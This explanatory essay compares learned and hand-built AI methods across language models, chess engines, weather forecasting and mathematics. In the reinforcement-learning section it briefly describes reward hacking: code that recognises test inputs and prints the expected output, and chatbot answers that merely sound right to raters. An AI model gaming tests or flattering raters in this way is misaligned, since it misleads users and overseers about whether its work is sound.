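Learning to guess words can teach a system other things too. To give the right word a high probability after "The capital of Mongolia is", the network needs a fact, and after "27 + 15 =" it needs either a memorised sum or a way to add. Language models that compress text better also tend to do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average test scores against how well they compressed text, and the points lay close to a straight line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,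 writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the varied methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Pretraining loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Loss figures are comparable only when measured on the same text. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed held-out set of its own code; a different set would give different numbers. Loss also doesn't measure how useful a model is. A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model,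 lets it apply what it knows to a task.

### Reward instead of examples

Post-training usually begins with more imitation, this time of good answers to questions. Somebody has to supply those answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system instead tries something, receives a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to do whatever led to a high reward. The matchbox machine for noughts and crosses learned this way. The reward measures how good the result was but doesn't show which move was responsible or what would have been better, so the system usually needs many attempts.

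In games, *self-play* provides those attempts. The system plays against a copy of itself, as Samuel's Alpha played Beta, so its opponent improves as it does and it never runs out of games. AlphaGo Zero combined self-play with a tree search guided by a neural network, as in AlphaGo. The network trained on the moves the search had preferred and on the winner of each game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

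Self-play needs clear rules and a definite winner, which a request for advice does not have. For chatbots, developers first based the reward on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. This makes answers more helpful, but the model can also learn to give answers that merely sound right to the raters.

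Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable reward because a computer can check the result. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, pass a proof to a proof checker, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write a good solution for the model to copy. One common method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to the same problem. Suppose it writes eight and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each right answer counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the right answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. A separate limit keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

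If all eight answers are wrong, none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from. This is why reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time gets at least one right answer in 90 per cent of groups of eight, but a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts does so in fewer than 1 per cent. As a model improves, it starts to occasionally solve problems that used to be beyond it, and it can learn from those too.

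Checking only the result doesn't show whether the method was sound. A solution with a mistake in the middle can still arrive at the right number, and code can pass a test by recognising the test's input and printing the expected output. Training then reinforces the mistake or the trick because, as with Samuel's "give-away" checkers, the system gets better at whatever raises its score.

### Reasoning models

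A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a hard question at once, all the work must fit into one pass through the network. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) compares the result to a snap answer, which may be clever but is rarely enough for advanced mathematics or programming. The model can work through harder problems by writing down intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which become part of the text it reads before producing the next token. For 47 × 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then only has to add the two.

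Earlier models would often write out intermediate steps if the user asked them to think step by step, but they were imitating worked solutions in their training text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. It was the first widely used *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. The reward depends mainly on the final result, so habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working, become more common without people having to write examples of them. A reasoning model can also use more computation on a harder problem by writing more.

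*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The pretraining loss does not measure any of these gains. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can favour a solution that nobody has written down.

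OpenAI's figures suggest that this second stage matters a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at pure prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The figures cover one company and a small set of held-out code, so "almost entirely" may be too strong, but the later models were far more capable. It is still unclear when written reasoning helps, according to the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Harvard study that used more than 23 million logic statements.

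### When training stops

Once a company releases a language model, its parameters normally stay fixed. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a certain date, freeze its parameters, test it and release it, and people then use the frozen version for months. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its parameters, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

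The same chatbot can still use what the user tells it. If the user explains that "florp" means a late train, it can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, because the explanation is part of the text from which it predicts each new token. This text, called the model's *context*, can be very long. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. But the explanation doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is lost when a new conversation starts.

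Chatbots that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and add the relevant ones to the context. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Under Mitchell's broad definition, a model with a growing file of notes learns, as Riddle's database did. Unlike training, though, adding notes leaves the model unchanged, so the improvement disappears if someone deletes them.

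Longer reasoning doesn't change the parameters either. A reasoning model may spend an hour finding a proof, yet start from scratch if given the same problem the next day. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra computation can improve the answer to one question but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

There are good reasons to freeze a model. If every user's feedback changed it, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could gradually damage its older abilities. Earlier safety tests may also no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after its release, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos, according to Transformer.

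### Continual learning in 2026

Research on *continual learning* aims to let a system keep improving as new data arrive, without retraining it from scratch or losing what it has already learned. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose someone trains the finished Celsius converter further on the Kelvin scale, where 0, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 273, 283 and 293. Gradient descent moves w to 10 and b to 273. The program now converts to Kelvin but can no longer convert to Fahrenheit, because the new values of its two parameters have replaced the old ones.

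Mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, does not help this converter. It would settle halfway, at w = 14 and b = 152.5, and be wrong on both scales. Replay works well in a large network, which has room for both rules. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe in which models of up to 10 billion parameters were trained on new text mixed with a small share of the old text, and did almost as well as before on the old material. Other methods limit changes to whichever parameters matter most for earlier tasks, so that those stay close to their old values, or give each task its own part of the network.

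The survey also describes evidence that forgetting depends partly on how a model trains. In one set of experiments on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more during further training. Another study found that some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there, and that freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented the problem. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitation because the model trains on its own answers, so the updates move it less far from its earlier behaviour.

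*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model trained on three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology. In another, it had to pick up facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing those that had stayed the same. In a third, it had to predict from companies' annual filings whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The table gives results for four of the methods.

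| Method | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's instructions (GEPA) | Took up changed facts better than any other method | Gained almost 40 per cent in finance, then lost nearly all of it after the biology stage |
| Training the model while holding it close to its previous version (SDFT) | Finished all three subjects at or above its starting level | Score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
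| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Took up changed facts best among the methods that alter the parameters | Lost accuracy on company filings, where the reward was noisy |
| Adding a small trained component to a frozen model (Cartridges) | Kept a steady 55 to 58 per cent accuracy on company filings | Learned little from new subjects or changed facts |

No method handled every kind of change, and the methods' strengths seem to conflict. For example, keeping a model close to an earlier version protects old skills but makes old beliefs harder to remove. The study used one fairly small model and did not let it reason before answering, so the ranking might differ for the largest models.

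A narrower experiment tested whether a model can learn individual facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, one after another, then asked them questions that did not contain the fact, so a right answer had to come from the weights. For comparison, the researchers gave the original model the fact in its prompt. When the training data simply stated each fact, accuracy on a fact fell to 1 per cent after training on 20 more. With broader study material about each fact, accuracy was 46 per cent.

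The models still assigned most of the forgotten facts a much higher probability than before training, but no longer gave them in answer to the questions. Among the models trained on bare statements, 70 per cent of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the newest fact. Putting a forgotten fact from the study material back into the prompt raised accuracy on its questions to between 77 and 80 per cent. The researchers concluded that context is more reliable than the weights for facts that have to last or be used together with other facts.

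Much of the practical work has therefore moved outside the model. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts a lasting improvement as continual learning whether it is stored in memories, in instructions that an AI agent revises itself or in the weights. In the comparison of eight methods, an agent that kept a written playbook from earlier attempts completed 46.5 per cent of three-step tasks in Gmail, compared with 32.4 per cent without one. The advantage persisted on longer tasks, but the agent's success rate was close to zero by ten steps.

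Other researchers are changing the network itself. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. In Google's Nested Learning design, some layers change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less. Liu's standard is much higher. A system should, in Liu's view, collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

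Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. For general language models, the experiments published that summer fall well short of this, although AI companies may have better methods they have not published. Continual learning is easier for narrow systems, because the kind of change they must adapt to is known in advance. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration while still making good predictions for the older ones, without access to all the old sensor data. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the other methods tested, including ordinary further training and a separate model for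 each configuration.

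## What happened when both approaches were tried on the same problem?

Chess is a better test of learning against calculation than Go, the game AlphaGo won. Hand-written chess programs had been beating the best human players for years when a learned system first challenged them. In Go, nobody had found good rules for scoring a position, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games. Weather forecasting, like chess, has a strong method based on calculation. In mathematics the two approaches have mostly been used on different problems, but the results still show what each can do.

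### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that can learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, first described it in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and a year later in the journal *Science*, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Its chess opponent was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs.

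Stockfish 8 worked much like Deep Blue, with hand-written features and alpha-beta pruning. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning, so it was close to a pure calculating program.

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. It spends most of its time on moves that the network rates as likely and that have led to good positions so far, but it also tries moves it has seldom visited. The share of visits that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, so the network trains to match it. For each position, the loss is

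(z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …),

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π is each move's share of the search and p is the probability the network gave it. Suppose AlphaZero won a game from a position where the network had predicted 0.2. The first part of the loss is 0.8², or 0.64. If there were three moves, and the search gave them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its visits when the network had given them 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the second part is 1.14. It would fall to 0.80 if the network agreed with the search exactly.

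AlphaZero trained for nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to play the training games and 16 newer ones to adjust the network. A single chip would have taken more than two years to play four hours' worth of those games.

### Was the match fair?

In the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* collected reactions from leading players and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its developers had put a lot of work into programming when it should spend longer on a move. He also said that the version used was a year old, ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a table of already searched positions that was far too small for that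 many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop.

The match in the *Science* paper met most of these objections.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
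| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the TCEC |
| Stockfish's table of searched positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |

Pete (2018) reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* for Chess.com that Stockfish also had a database of perfect play for endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero won extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong book of opening moves, and against Stockfish 8 in games that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship.

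Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57 per cent, so its lead on the Elo scale shrank from about 100 points to about 50. The first match had probably made it look stronger than it was. But AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost 6 under championship conditions, so it was clearly the stronger program, at least on that hardware.

The hardware is harder to make equal, because each program ran on the kind of machine it was built for. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, which were powerful but not a supercomputer. ChessBase, a chess news site, compared each TPU to a graphics card costing about $1,200. Stockfish could not have used such chips because it was designed for ordinary processors.

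Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 60,000. AlphaZero still won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind only when Stockfish had 30 times as long. Silver and colleagues suggest that the neural network let AlphaZero concentrate on the most promising lines, much as a person does.

AlphaZero did more arithmetic than Stockfish, even with a tenth of the time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of AlphaZero's network as 27.6 million parameters. The network reused most of them at each of the board's 64 squares, so scoring one position took more than a billion multiplications. Stockfish's 44 cores ran at 2.2 billion cycles per second each, which left about 1,600 cycles per position. A core can do several operations in one cycle, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaZero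 must have been doing hundreds of times as much arithmetic per second. Because of learning, much more of the arithmetic went into judging each position and much less into visiting new ones.

The same algorithm won 91 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

### Chess without search

AlphaZero combines a learned network with search, so its victory does not show how much each contributed. Ruoss and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to find out by training a network that does not search.

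Researchers took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 0.05 seconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict those estimates. To play, the new program uses the network to rate each legal move in the current position and chooses the one with the highest rating, without analyzing the opponent's possible replies.

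The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz (fast) games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorised them.

The researchers also held a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. They tested each with its search and also without it, using only one of the network's two kinds of output at a time.

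| Player | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, predicted results only | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 |
| Leela, predicted results only | 2418 |
| Leela, with search | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer, no search | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, about 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

Search raised AlphaZero's Elo rating from 1777 to 2470, which means an expected score of about 98 per cent against the version without search. The search used only 400 simulations per move, which the AlphaZero of the 2018 match would have finished in less than a hundredth of a second. Better learning also helped a lot. Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search.

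The rating of 2895 is harder to interpret than the other figures, because the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. People often resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games. If several moves all looked certain to win, it might switch between plans and never give checkmate. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on quite the same scale. Lichess ratings differ from official ones as well, so 2895 does not put the network above the human record of 2882.

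Much of the network's ability also came from search. Labelling its training data took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years. This search took place before the game instead of during it, and the network learned to approximate the results.

That approximation is weaker on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network after removing every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. On ordinary boards, all its moves were legal, and 56 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. On boards with extra pieces, 97 per cent were legal but only 30 per cent matched. In extreme positions built with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent were legal and 2 per cent matched. The network could apply what it had learned about how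 pieces move to almost any board, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. Programmers give a search program the rules, so it doesn't make illegal moves, and it can work out the consequences of a position that nobody has seen before.

### The strongest engines combine both

Stockfish's developers responded to the learned programs by adopting part of their method. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written scoring formula, but they kept the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network trained on the scores that millions of positions received after a moderately deep search. It learned to predict these scores without doing the search. Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its weights to predict the results of a search. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update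 part of the calculation instead of running the whole network again, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor.

The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish still became stronger. In a 60,000-game test against the version with the old formula, it won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The gap later grew to about 250 points, and the developers deleted the old formula in August 2023, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the Lichess forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*.

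This is the cleanest of the chess comparisons, because the two versions shared a search and ran on the same hardware. It shows that learning can score positions better than experts' rules, even when the extra arithmetic halves the speed. Hand-written programs could still win after AlphaZero appeared, though. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists two finals that Stockfish won against Leela while still using the old formula, by 10 wins to 9 in early 2019 and by 23 to 16 in the summer of 2020.

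Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, and its network was trained on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. The top engine now combines evaluations learned partly from Leela, a program descended from AlphaZero's ideas, with a faster search than Stockfish 8 had. Stockfish 19 followed in September and is up to 44 points stronger. In the TCEC final that ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41. Leela, which had lost to Stockfish in 11 earlier finals, did not reach this one. Leela also combines a network with a search, but it uses a larger network and examines fewer positions.

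### Forecasting the weather

Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, divides a traditional weather forecast into three stages: observations, data assimilation and the physics-based forecast. Data assimilation combines measurements from satellites, balloons and weather stations with an earlier forecast to produce an analysis, which is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A supercomputer then applies the equations of physics to the analysis in short time steps.

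Most learned models replace only the last stage. During training, they receive an analysis and learn to predict a later one, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. To forecast several days ahead, they start each prediction from the previous one. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in less than a minute on a single TPU.

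The usual standard of comparison is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the best physics-based models. GraphCast's developers tested it against HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on the weather of 2018. GraphCast had the smaller average error in 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and number of days ahead, according to *GraphCast* (2022). Most of the exceptions were at the greatest heights tested, in the lower stratosphere. Without the top two levels, GraphCast was significantly better in 99.7 per cent of the remaining 1,180 comparisons.

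The way such tests measure error can favour blurred forecasts over realistic ones. Suppose a storm will bring 10 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances, and none to the other. A forecast that picks a town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 millimetres in both towns the other half, so its squared error is either 0 or 100 and averages 50. A forecast of 5 millimetres for both towns always has a squared error of 25, so it scores better, even though it describes weather that will not happen. A network trained to reduce squared error learns to blur its forecasts in this way, and Lang and Magnusson confirm that the first learned models produced overly smooth weather maps.

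GraphCast's developers checked how much of its advantage came from blurring by applying the most favourable amount of blur to each set of forecasts. GraphCast still won 88.0 per cent of the comparisons, so its lead was not just the result of blurring. But someone who needs to know how strong a storm might become is still better off with a forecast that has not been blurred.

Later systems deal with this by producing a set of different forecasts, called an ensemble, as physics-based forecasters already did. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. It produces each 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model. It added an ensemble version in July. ECMWF (2025)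 reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said that making a forecast took about a thousandth of the energy the physics-based model needs. In a later review, ECMWF found that both versions of AIFS had beaten their physics-based counterparts on most measures, both at the surface and higher in the atmosphere.

The accuracy comparison is reasonably fair, since both kinds of model forecast the same days and the centre that ran the physics model found the same result as the company that built GraphCast. The energy comparison is less fair because it covers making the forecast but not training the model or producing its training data, which come from physics models. Without physics simulation, AIFS would have had little to learn from and no starting point for its forecasts. ECMWF first trains the ensemble version of AIFS on the years 1979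 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics simulation to fill the gaps between old measurements. According to ECMWF's notes on the second version, the model then trains on more recent analyses from the physics-based system and starts each new forecast from such an analysis.

ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence with a model that forecasts directly from observations. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI-DOP* as research in progress.

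AIFS also misses small features because its grid spacing is about 28 kilometres, compared with about 9 for the physics model. Learned models do worse where their training data are thin. ECMWF attributed one fault in the second version of AIFS to a shortage of data on winter sea ice. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) found a weakness in the south of the country in winter and recommended further training for that region. Ordinary training also doesn't make a network obey physics, but developers can add physical constraints by hand. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limits ruling out physically impossible values substantially improved the rain forecasts.

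Neither kind of model has replaced the other. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both, giving its machine-learning model, AIFS, its first forecasts of waves and snow cover, and the physics-based model a closer link between air, ocean and sea ice. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that errors in the physics model's ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10 per cent, though rain forecasts improved by no more than 1 per cent. Improvements to the physics model also give the machine-learning models better data to learn from.

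### An exhaustive proof

In mathematics, calculation is strongest when a question comes down to a finite number of cases. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

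There are 2^7,825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, or about 10^2,355, so no computer could try them one by one. The researchers used a solver for Boolean satisfiability, which works out what follows from each choice. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. Eventually the chain leads to a triple that must be all one colour. The solver can then discard every colouring that starts with the same choices, which is similar to pruning in chess.

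The researchers split the problem into about a million parts and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. No person can read it, and it gives little idea why the limit is 7,825. But it covers every case, and a separate program checked it.

### A counterexample that nobody could have searched for

This method could not settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, because the conjecture concerns infinitely many formulas. These formulas are polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and produce a list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Celsius formula is a simple example with one number. A map is reversible if no two inputs give the same output. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map is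 reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

This is easy to prove for one number. The determinant is then the slope, and a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, which is easy to run backwards, as with the Celsius formula. For two or more numbers, mathematicians had found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

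On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three numbers. The post on X was so casual that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* took its headline from it. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. The map turns x, y and z into

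(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it would be reversible if the conjecture were true. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible and the conjecture is false. Anyone can check the outputs with school arithmetic. For the second input, xy is −3/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −1.5 + 4.875 − 3.375 = 0, and the third is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

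The mathematician Terence Tao, writing in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this an extremely quick verification, but thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. The map's highest terms have degree seven, meaning that each multiplies seven variables together, counting repeats. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, and the map consists of three polynomials, so there are 360 coefficients to choose. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) A program that tried only −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would have to test about 10^172 maps, far more than Shannon's 10^120 games of chess. It would still miss this map, which has larger coefficients.

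Mathematicians soon found a reason why the map works, which Tao explains through multiplication. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear ones, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which linear factor is kept separate. Multiplying the two factors gives the same cubic each time, so three inputs lead to one output. But near any one of these inputs, it remains clear which factor was kept separate, so the map is reversible there. The hard part is fitting this into ordinary three-dimensional space, which works only because of a coincidence that Tao could verify but not fully explain. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They account for which terms appear in the map but call its coefficients an open problem, although Tao's derivation produces essentially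 the same map, including the coefficients.

The two results are not a fair comparison of the two approaches. Heule and his colleagues had to show that no colouring exists, so their program had to deal with every case, whereas refuting the Jacobian conjecture took only one counterexample. That counterexample is also a single success, so we can't tell from it how often such attempts fail, and the conjecture is still open for maps with two numbers. But it does show that a learned system can find something in a space where trying the possibilities one by one is hopeless.

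The counterexample had not become part of the model's knowledge, though. When Cook asked Claude about it a couple of days later, Claude answered that no counterexample had been found (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

### How a proof checker confirms a learned system's work

Language models also produce convincing but wrong proofs, and few results are as easy to check by hand as this map. Mathematicians can instead use a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle, which is a calculating program in the strict sense.

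A person or a language model first writes the definitions, theorem and proof in the checker's formal language. The checker then tests whether each step, even one an expert would consider obvious, follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. A small core program makes the final decision, so people need to trust only that core, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. For the Jacobian counterexample, the proof has to show that the determinant simplifies to −2, that the map sends two different inputs to the same output, and that such a map has no inverse.

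Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle on the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published checks in Lean the same day. Ordinary mathematical software can also do the calculation, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for it, but the reader then has to trust a much larger program.

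This division of work suits both methods. A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts would be useless to someone who had to read all thousand, but a checker can reject the other 999 with little computation. The model's unreliability then matters much less, and the checker doesn't have to come up with proofs. Chess has no check as decisive, because even a deep search rarely proves that a move is best. Weather forecasts can only be checked by waiting.

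A checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. If someone defines the determinant wrongly, a flawless proof may be about something else. The Isabelle check therefore includes a proof that the entries used to calculate the determinant are the map's derivatives. A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem. This is quick for the Jacobian counterexample, but it may take an expert much longer for a new theory with hundreds of definitions.

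## Is learning only calculation on a larger scale?

In the literal sense, learning is only calculation, because a learned system does nothing but arithmetic, both while it trains and while it runs. But people who argue about the question are usually asking whether the amount of arithmetic alone explains what learned systems can do, or whether data and training methods add something that a faster calculator would still lack.

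### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, and they enjoy it, but progress then levels off and an approach that uses more computation and less human knowledge overtakes theirs. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation.

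Sutton groups search and learning together as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get. On this view, Deep Blue and AlphaGo won for the same reason. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because it had roughly 75 times as many processors and each was about 100 times better.

That increase can't explain AlphaGo's victory by itself. Even with ideal pruning, each extra half-move in Go multiplies the work by about 16, the square root of 250, so a Deep Blue 7,500 times as fast would have searched only about three half-moves deeper. It would also have lacked a good method for scoring Go positions, which AlphaGo acquired through training.

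Michael Nielsen, a science writer who says he is not an expert in this field, objects that Deep Blue was also a triumph of chess knowledge. One of its rules gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers thought this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses that a program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He offers no evidence, but the amount of computation required supports his guess. AlphaZero's network needs more than a billion multiplications to score one position, so Deep Blue's 30 ordinary processors could have scored only a handful of positions per second with it. Even if Sutton is right about which methods win "ultimately", that is little help to someone choosing a method for the next five years.

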